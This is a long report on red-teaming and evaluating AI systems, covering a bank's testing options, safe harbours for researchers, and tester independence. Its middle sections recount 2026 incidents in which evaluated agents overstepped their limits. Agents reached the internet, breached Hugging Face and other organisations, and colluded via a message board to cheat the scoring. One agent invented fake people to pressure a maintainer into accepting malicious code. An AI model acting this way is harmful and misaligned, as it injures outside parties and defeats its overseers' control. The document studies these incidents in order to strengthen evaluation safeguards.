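A model company has good reasons to refuse to let a customer's testers test its servers. Other customers' data passes through those servers, and a test that interrupted the service would affect all of them. If the company refuses, the bank has four ways to get at least some of the evidence it wanted.

The best form of permission is a contractual right to test, which the bank has to negotiate before it signs, while it can still choose another supplier. The contract might allow a yearly test in a separate environment, by testers both sides accept. A small company buying on standard terms will rarely get this. The bank has more leverage because DORA requires its contracts for critical functions to include certain rights of access and audit.

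ETSI's standard helps the bank to some extent. Anyone who uses an external component must assess its AI-specific risks. Anyone who works with an external provider must carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider also follows the standard. Contracts with cloud hosts should support compliance. Developers must support the operator's tests and should share the findings of their own. These provisions are useful in a negotiation, but they do not give an operator the right to attack a supplier's servers. The standard also does not define "support", so a developer could claim to have complied by offering a test account and an engineer to answer questions, or by offering only a link to its documentation.

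The second option is the supplier's own test report. It may cover things the bank could never test, such as the separation between customers or the protection of the weights. But the supplier has chosen the scope and probably the testers, and may show only a summary. The bank should ask which model version and systems the testers attacked and when, what they left out, and whether anyone retested the fixes. ETSI also recommends that developers document a model's guardrails, limitations and likely failures for system operators. This documentation helps the bank decide where to focus its own tests.

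The bank needs no permission to test a replica that it builds from software it may copy. This works well for the document store and orchestration software, but badly for a model that only the supplier can run, because a substitute model may follow hidden instructions more or less often. The direct tests of the payment tool don't use a model, so the bank can run them without sending the supplier any prompts.

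The last option is to test only at the interface, by sending prompts through the bank's own account. *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), a blog post by the testing firm Schellman, describes how responsibilities are usually divided. The model provider secures its interface and network, while the customer protects its access keys, checks how its app displays the model's replies, and monitors use so that an intruder cannot run up a large bill. Testers can still test everything the customer is responsible for. Schellman sells such tests, but this advice seems uncontroversial.

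Interface tests can also measure how often the model obeys a planted instruction, if the testers are allowed enough attempts. If the model obeys once in 200 attempts, as in the earlier example, and the attempts are independent, a test of 200 attempts has about a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of missing the problem. Testers need roughly 600 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. ETSI requires developers who offer an interface to defend it against attack, for example by limiting how fast customers can send requests. Such a limit could stop a test well short of 600 attempts, which is another reason to arrange the test with the supplier.

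Sometimes all four options together provide too little evidence. Under ETSI's standard, a system operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured component must justify the choice in writing, share the justification with its users, assess the risk and put mitigating controls in place. The bank might well look for another supplier if it had to tell its customers that nobody could check the component that reads their letters.

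### Researchers who have no contract

Outside researchers find many flaws in AI systems while working without a client or a signed agreement. They rely on the company's public terms for permission to test. Longpre and colleagues, who test models themselves, found that leading developers' terms prohibited much of this work in 2024, including jailbreaks and attempts to bypass safeguards. A company could close a researcher's account without giving a reason.

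To the group's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, suspended accounts most often. It repeatedly suspended the account of the artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's authors, who tested whether its model reproduced copyrighted images. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Midjourney's terms also warned users that if they knowingly infringed others' rights and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

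Testers faced legal threats as well as bans. Besides the CFAA, a US company can use section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers responded by studying milder attacks or by sharing results only with close contacts. Others worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without risk of suspension. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, and the paper withholds the details of most suspensions to protect people's anonymity. The authors also point out that they heard only from people who had gone ahead with safety research, not from those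 the terms had deterred altogether. It is therefore hard to say how common the problem was, but the wording of the terms is on record.

The paper proposes that developers make two voluntary commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow the developer's disclosure rules. The developer would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA and waive the terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sued, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and to reinstate those suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would stay within the published scope, avoid harm to users and keep flaws confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

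One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, so a person who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would not be protected. This seems right for lawsuits. The reply is weaker for account bans, because the company has to decide while the prompts are still arriving, and a dangerous answer does its damage as soon as someone has it. Finding the researchers among the banned users would also be a lot of work. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or almost 8,000 a day, and probably few of them belonged to researchers.

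The paper proposes two solutions to this difficulty. Universities or non-profit bodies could vet researchers in advance and give them access through the institution's own keys, and the institution would be responsible for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could run a transparent appeals process for suspensions. Of the seven companies that Longpre and colleagues examined, only three showed any sign of having one. Advance vetting seems to answer the misuse objection better, but it favours people with institutional connections. Southen, for example, might not have found a university to vouch for him. A company could also choose only friendly partners.

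A company can give up its own right to sue, but it cannot bind prosecutors or other companies. Some outputs, particularly certain images, are illegal to produce whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidance or legislate for such cases. A later policy memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), notes that the US Congress encourages companies to protect security research but has not done the same for AI safety research. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists the enforcement, incentives and governance of safe harbours as unresolved.

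Some companies have moved towards the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the paper, and in July 2024 it promised in its bounty rules to protect research on model issues that followed its policy. Adobe has widened its bounty to include planted instructions and how its models behave under attack. But *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found no major developer that comprehensively protected outside evaluation.

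The clearest adoption so far is by the platform HackerOne (2026), which in January 2026 published a standard AI safe harbour that its customers can add to their programmes. A customer that adopts it promises not to sue, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. HackerOne also says a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards.

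Anthropic, which hosts its bounty on the platform, has kept more control. Its policy of May 2026 protects people who act in good faith "in our sole determination". Longpre and colleagues had objected to this kind of wording two years earlier. HackerOne's record of the programme from that month does not show that Anthropic had adopted the AI safe harbour. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its rules, so the practical difference may be small in ordinary cases. The difference matters when findings embarrass the company, because researchers most need protection then.

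HackerOne's safe harbour covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, so it has the same limit as a contract with a testing firm. If the bank adopted it and invited the public to attack its assistant, strangers' hostile prompts would reach the model company through the bank's account. The model company would have made no promise to allow this, and might suspend the bank. The terms of GitHub, the code-hosting company, address part of this problem. Before GitHub passes details of a report to an affected third party, it obtains that party's commitment not to take legal action against the researcher. Before opening the programme, the bank could ask the model company for the same commitment, and for one not to suspend its account.

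## Tests in 2026 that reached outside organisations without permission

When the bank hires penetration testers, it owns the target and has agreed to the attack. In an evaluation of a model's hacking ability, the model being tested is also the attacker, and the target is a network the evaluators invented, so nobody consents on its behalf. The developer wants to know how dangerous a new model could be before releasing it. The task is often a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

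Testing a model's ability to carry out attacks is safe only while the model cannot reach real systems. If the test environment has an open connection, any organisation with a system on the internet can become a target, and none of them knows about the test. Human testers who end up on a stranger's server have good reason to stop, since they could be committing a crime, but a model may carry on. Evaluators also switch off the filters that normally block attacks, to measure what the model can do without them. They may then repeat the test thousands of times, so even a rare departure from the scope will probably happen eventually.

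In the summer of 2026, three developers and a government institute disclosed that this had happened in their tests.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI built and ran its own test environment, using exercises from ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents, which are models that work through a task using software tools, were permitted only to solve these exercises inside sandboxes (isolated computing environments) without direct internet access. They could get software packages only from a store that OpenAI hosted on its own network.

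The agents reached the internet through that store and looked for answers to the exercises. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also misused a customer's account at a company OpenAI does not name, and an application that another customer ran on the cloud platform Modal.

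METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole evaluation, and then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. The sandboxes therefore had not isolated the agents from each other or from the internet.

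OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents overloaded the package store. OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it with some fixes and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on the warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

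Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the intrusion with its own tests. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A separate alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to files the agents had left behind, which contained Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and announced the incident a day later (OpenAI, 2026). It also told the maker of the package store's software about the flaws the agents had used.

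OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym, removed the package store from the research environment, and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the research model. It is adding independent layers of network control, as well as monitors that examine the models' reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, the June alert also reached people in time, and they let the run continue.

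The outside investigation provides little evidence about that decision. According to METR's opening statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set those dates. The period started on the day the evaluations resumed, after the June alert.

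### One contractor and three developers

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models attacked three real organisations. All six runs used an environment from Irregular, a company that builds hacking exercises for AI developers and helps to run them.

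The models had to find a flag in a fictional network. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where they could look. They actually had internet access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. The evaluators had relied on the models being offline, and nobody had checked that they were.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the invented target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems ran. One of them belonged to a security company, whose systems the model then entered. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets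 and broke into a third company's application.

The earliest of these attacks took place in April. Anthropic began its search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. It initially reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The search also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The incident took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in an exercise by the same contractor. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It says it has now notified everyone affected, and it has agreed to an investigation by METR that will last at least eight weeks and include access to staff.

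Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. According to a Reuters report in The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access during a test, and that the model had exploited a flaw in a third party's service. Meta did not name the third party. Reuters also cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had altered the third party's internal environment. In a letter, the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment and real-time detection, and how the company authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

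Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during tests with the contractor Irregular. CyberScoop identifies GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models. The Hugging Face incident was separate and began in OpenAI's own environment.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in an environment it ran itself. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on two simulated networks. This time, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 out-of-scope actions that affected or targeted real people and organisations.

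The worst case involved an open-source project. One agent tried to get the project's maintainer to accept malicious code, and made up several people who argued for it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but admits that in several cases the outcome depended on someone being vigilant.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These are not stable rates, because some agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online.

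AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit how they used the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going beyond the scope. But eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports that, according to OpenAI, its model's two actions used the internet in ways the prompt prohibited. The prompts may have differed between runs. If they didn't, AISI and OpenAI disagreed about the scope.

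The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic, and within an hour AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. Before publishing its account on 4 August, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI now requires a reason for giving agents internet access. It is also introducing live monitoring and extra checks that tasks can be solved the intended way.

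### Who was responsible

The companies involved give different accounts of who was responsible. Meta's statement points to Irregular's configuration. Anthropic writes that both it and its partner could have checked the connections and reviewed the logs more thoroughly, and that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in its environments and that models then took offensive actions in the real world. A spokesperson had earlier told Reuters that Meta's case was the same issue Anthropic had already disclosed, and that it involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack.

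Irregular also treated the cases as a single incident, no matter how many outside parties they affected. The Record quotes a critic, Woodward, who objects that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He is right, if only because each organisation has to check its own data and inform its own customers.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that Anthropic's four cases are a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent model failures. The shared contractor explains why models from several developers could reach the internet, but not what the models did once online. It is also irrelevant to the Hugging Face and AISI incidents, in which the organisations ran the tests themselves.

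Anthropic has since changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had first reported as an encouraging sign that the internal research model stopped by itself when it concluded that its target was real, but that model kept going in most of its reruns.

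The contractor's mistake gave the models access to outside organisations, and the models used that access in ways that caused harm. A contractor can be responsible for the access, but the developer remains responsible for the models' behaviour, because only the developer trains them and it also decides to supply them without the usual safeguards.

The affected organisations have said much less in public. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was working out what it could do. This matches OpenAI's explanation that the agents were trying to solve the evaluation. Whatever the agent's motive, Hugging Face still had to deal with an intrusion. Most of the other victims remain anonymous, so nearly everything the public knows about them comes from the organisations whose tests caused the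 damage.

### What test agreements now need

After the July incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the practices listed in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These practices are a good basis for a contract, but they do not specify who checks the evaluator's work. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection, so it seems sensible for the contractor to verify the isolation and for the developer to repeat the check before it provides the model.

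#### Verified isolation

Cyber evaluations under Anthropic's rules have no internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model's own interface, and evaluators verify this before each evaluation. They also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This would be a better check than reading the settings, because OpenAI's settings blocked direct internet access but the agents went through a service they needed for their work.

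If a test needs the internet, the agreement should list the permitted destinations and explain why each is necessary. It should also cover storage and passwords that several agents share, since OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared service. Evaluators should check that no invented company has the name or web address of a real one.

Anthropic also wants each prompt to state the targets, permitted actions and network limits, and to phrase them as instructions. If somebody leaves a connection open, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. In the reruns, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, which offers some support for explicit limits. The clues had less effect on Mythos 5, so written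 limits can't replace isolation.

The task must also have a solution within those limits. OpenAI names impossible tasks as one cause of its incident, and two of Anthropic's three July incidents began when a model could not reach its intended target. Evaluators can catch such problems with little effort by confirming that the target is online and the intended route works.

#### Live supervision

Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. If reviewers had read a random 1% of the runs, they would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of seeing at least one of the six, and only after the attack was over.

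Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, ample time for a live monitor to intervene. Anthropic asks evaluators to give the monitor the scope of the exercise, so that it can alert a person and end any run that goes outside that scope. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its own tests on the recorded incidents. A different monitor, which reviews the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it judged from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A contract should therefore require monitoring of actions and network traffic as well as reasoning.

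#### A stop procedure

OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert on 27 June but still had to judge whether it was serious. An agreement can settle some of these cases in advance. As in the bank's rules of engagement, a request to an address outside the permitted list should end the run automatically. The developer and the contractor should also each be able to stop a test without the other's approval. OpenAI's new rule is a reasonable model for less clear signals. OpenAI expects alerted teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

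Stopping a test has to include shutting down every running copy of the model. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, then found another version still running on 29 July. The model also needs a way to end its task. According to Anthropic, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The agreement should also require an explanation of what the agents did before testing resumes, approved by someone outside the team that wants the test results. OpenAI resumed its evaluations two days after it discovered that agents had compromised the package store. At that point, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

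#### Notice to outsiders

The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing, so they might never have learned of the attacks if Anthropic had kept quiet. The contract should specify who tells an affected organisation and how quickly. Anthropic took three days after identifying the incidents. A first warning within 24 hours seems feasible, even if the details come later. The contractor must be free to give the warning itself and hand over the relevant logs, regardless of its confidentiality agreement with the developer.

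Both sides should also keep complete transcripts and network logs for an outside investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work.

The bank needs the same terms if its penetration testers use AI agents. Somebody else's test could also reach the bank's systems, so it should publish a security contact and make sure someone answers. When Anthropic announced its incidents, it was still trying to contact one of the three organisations its models had attacked.

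## Who should do the testing, and what makes a tester independent

The bank could have its own staff do the testing, hire a firm, invite the public to take part, or rely on tests the model company has already run. These testers differ in what they know, what they can access, and how much they would lose by finding something serious.

### The candidates

| Tester | Knows most about | Incentive | Cost to the tested company | Access |
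|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model company's own team | How the model and its safeguards work | Wants a safe product, but the employer wants to release it | Salaries | Everything, from early in development |
| The bank's own staff | Customers, fraud and the payment tool | The bank bears the losses, but also wants to launch | Salaries | Everything the bank owns, and the model's interface |
| Contracted firm | Attack techniques and other clients' mistakes | Wants the client to hire it again | Fees, usually by the day | Whatever the contract grants |
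| Government institute | Severe risks, such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons | Public safety, but needs developers to cooperate | Staff time | Whatever the developer agrees to |
| Non-profit evaluator | Dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour in models | Its reputation, but needs developers to cooperate | Staff time and computing, sometimes a fee | Whatever the developer agrees to |
| Bug-bounty participants | Very varied | Earn money for each valid report | Rewards, and staff to sort the reports | Usually the same as a customer's |
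| Experts in a field | Whether an answer is correct, dangerous or illegal | A fee, and sometimes an early look at the model | Fees | Usually the interface |

The model company's own team starts out knowing much more about the model than outside testers do. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test, because they see the early results and know how the company developed the model. Internal teams can also do testing that trade secrets or legal problems would prevent outsiders from doing.

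A tester needs scientific knowledge, not just skill in breaking into systems, to judge whether a recipe for a toxin would work. OpenAI had scientists assess how well its o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments. For the bank, the comparable experts are a fraud investigator, who can tell which misleading answers would cost customers money, and a lawyer, who knows where information becomes investment advice. Ahmad and colleagues warn that such experts will need to know more as models improve, and that early access can give them an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

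Bounty hunters are the only testers in the table whose pay normally rises with the number of flaws they find. But they have no duty to say what they left untested, so the bank can conclude very little from a month without reports.

Government institutes and non-profit evaluators focus on the most capable models and are unlikely to test a bank's assistant. The bank can ask its supplier which of them tested the model and what they found. For its own system, the bank could sensibly combine in-house tests of every release, tests by a contracted firm before launch and after major changes, and a few days' work from the investigator and the lawyer.

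### The four parts of independence

An external tester works for someone other than the organisation whose system is being tested. This is easy to verify, but independence is harder to establish. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, lists nine outside organisations that tested OpenAI's GPT-5, including Microsoft's AI Red Team. Microsoft is external to OpenAI, but it is a major investor in the company and sells access to its models. Its testers may have done excellent work, but Microsoft stood to gain from a successful launch.

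*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as evaluation in which testers can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence, whether from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and model access. It adds that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue their work over time. In practice, independence depends on who pays the testers, who selects them, who controls their access and who controls their report.

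According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates outside assessors with money or subsidised computing, and never makes this depend on whether their findings are positive. A company can still influence a tester under such terms, because the tester may want another contract. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which they measure model usage.

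A company that picks its own testers can choose undemanding ones, so it never has to ask anyone to soften a finding. If outside readers know who the testers were, they can at least judge the choice. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind chose outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro based on their expertise but didn't name them.

**Who controls access.** Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority (control over what to test and how) from infrastructure authority (control over the computing, data, funding and model access the test needs). Someone with only design authority may plan a very good test but be unable to run it or repeat it on the next version. The length of access also matters. The longest continuous access OpenAI gave any outside evaluator before releasing GPT-5 was between two and three weeks.

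Google DeepMind's outside testers chose their own methods, but the company's staff then rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. Even if the staff acted in good faith, this let the company under test judge which findings mattered.

The table below gives a rough score for three kinds of tester. A 0 means the tested company decides alone, a 2 means it has no say, and a 1 means something in between.

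| | Firm that the bank hires to test its assistant | Government institute, such as AISI | Embedded evaluator, such as METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | 0: the bank | 2: taxpayers | 2: METR takes no fee |
| Who selects | 0: the bank | 1: the government sets up the institute, but the developer agrees to work with it | 0: Anthropic |
| Who controls access | 0: the bank | 0: the developer | 1: Anthropic, which has publicly promised broad access |
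| Who controls the report | 1: the firm writes it, and the bank decides who reads it | 1: the institute writes it, and the developer may ask for redactions | 1: METR writes it, and Anthropic may require narrow redactions |

A single zero can make the other scores worthless, so the columns should not be added up. A publicly funded institute that chooses its own wording has nothing to report if the developer won't let it test the model. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* describes the arrangement under which the American government's testing began in August 2024. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. Such an agreement is much weaker than a legal power to inspect.

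The scores also depend on whose interests are at stake. A firm that the bank pays has little reason to go easy on the model company, so it is quite independent when it tests the model through the bank's account, but much less so when it judges the bank's own payment tool. A customer of the bank who reads the report should give more weight to the findings about the model than to those about the payment tool.

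### The case for independent testing

The argument for bringing in independent testers rests on four premises:

1. Outsiders find flaws that the people who build or run a system have missed.
2. Insiders' interests affect how they judge and report the flaws they know about.
3. Outsiders who are free of those interests exist and can do the work.
4. Somebody acts on what they find.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for using third parties. In one example from Ahmad and colleagues, testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generator got past its filters for sexual content by using words for things that look similar, and the company strengthened the filters before release. In another, testers of GPT-4o found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked, which nobody had designed it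 to do.

Later tests by outsiders also found new flaws. brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI announcement, reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and that CAISI's demonstration attack got past the protections about half the time. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misbehaviour, and found "a number of novel vulnerabilities".

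The outside testers in these examples found flaws, but we can't tell from the examples how much insiders miss. None of the accounts gives the number of flaws that OpenAI's own testers had already found, or compares the outsiders with an internal team that had the same time and access. Fresh internal testers might have found some of the same vulnerabilities if given three more weeks.

The bank could measure this by giving its own staff and a contracted firm the same scope and keeping their lists separate until both finish. If the staff find 20 flaws, the firm finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the firm has found five that the staff missed. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total, by a method biologists use to count animals. The staff found two-thirds of the flaws on the firm's list (10 of 15). If they also found two-thirds of all flaws, the total is about 30. The two teams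 together found 25, so about five remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because flaws that are easy to find inflate the overlap.

The evidence that insiders' interests affect their judgement is more indirect. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI automating research and development, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's staff may have been too willing to accept a reassuring result, or they may have made mistakes that a second internal team might also have caught.

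Few AI developers, however, promise to have such a second team. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. The study measures written commitments, so some companies may do more than their documents promise. At a company with no internal auditor and no risk executive, an insider who finds a problem probably has to report it to someone who wants to release the model.

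Anthropic chose METR as a reviewer and controlled its access, but METR still published an unfavourable verdict. An evaluator that scores low on selection can therefore still write a critical report, at least when it takes no fee and cares about its reputation.

Adan and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion after examining 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, and the roles of ten government institutes in three joint tests by an international network. Evaluators who designed a test without controlling its infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, for example, Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no published record of Kenya running a model. The study relied on documents and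 a small sample, so the finding covers only these cases. But the same problem is plausible well beyond Africa, since METR and AISI also depend on other organisations for access to the models they test.

Outside evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear would make outside evaluation less useful, even with good contracts in place.

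Whether anyone acts on the findings varies. OpenAI says it fixed the ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities within one business day. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI needed six hours of expert red teaming to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works across many forbidden requests. OpenAI says it addressed the problem and that its own external red-teaming campaigns confirmed the fix. AISI's discovery was clearly useful, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public has only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

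The argument is strongest in claiming that outsiders find new flaws, and weakest on whether there are enough testers who control enough of their own access to count as independent.

### The case for relying on insiders

Microsoft made the best statement of the opposing view in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), written during the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The paper has no named author, but Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) lists it among the submissions of Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, which sent it to the German economics ministry on 8 April 2025. The company had objected to system-level testing in its response to the second draft.

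Microsoft argued that the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them but doesn't specify who should do so, and that Recital 114 explicitly allows internal or external testing. It added that the science of evaluation was young, that few outsiders were expert in the relevant risks, and that nobody had yet established how to tell whether an external test was valid. It therefore argued that compulsory outside assessment would use scarce resources for an uncertain benefit. Microsoft wanted the code to encourage outside assessment only if the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the developer lacked the expertise to assess those risks, and it could find qualified assessors.

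Microsoft has a good legal point, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the code is a voluntary way to show compliance. The code can therefore require more than the Act's minimum, and a developer that dislikes its terms can show compliance in another way. The condition about expertise is the least persuasive of the three. It leaves the developer to judge whether there are gaps in its expertise, and people are generally unaware of their own gaps. It also doesn't address conflicts of interest, which expert teams have as much as inexpert ones.

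The Future of Life Institute lobbied for the opposite rule. According to Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025), it wanted the code to require testing by qualified, independent third parties.

Qualified outside testers are scarce. CNBC describes the leading evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, without an established source of funding. In October 2026, Anthropic gave employee-level access to six METR employees. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that people with this much access also have as many documents to read as an employee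 does, though he still thought the arrangement was better than nothing.

The shortage of evaluators seems a better reason to start outside testing on a small scale than to make it optional. If developers can do without outside testing, few people will train as evaluators or fund an evaluation group. The shortage also matters less to the bank, which mostly needs testers who understand web software, payments and prompt attacks, not specialists in biological weapons.

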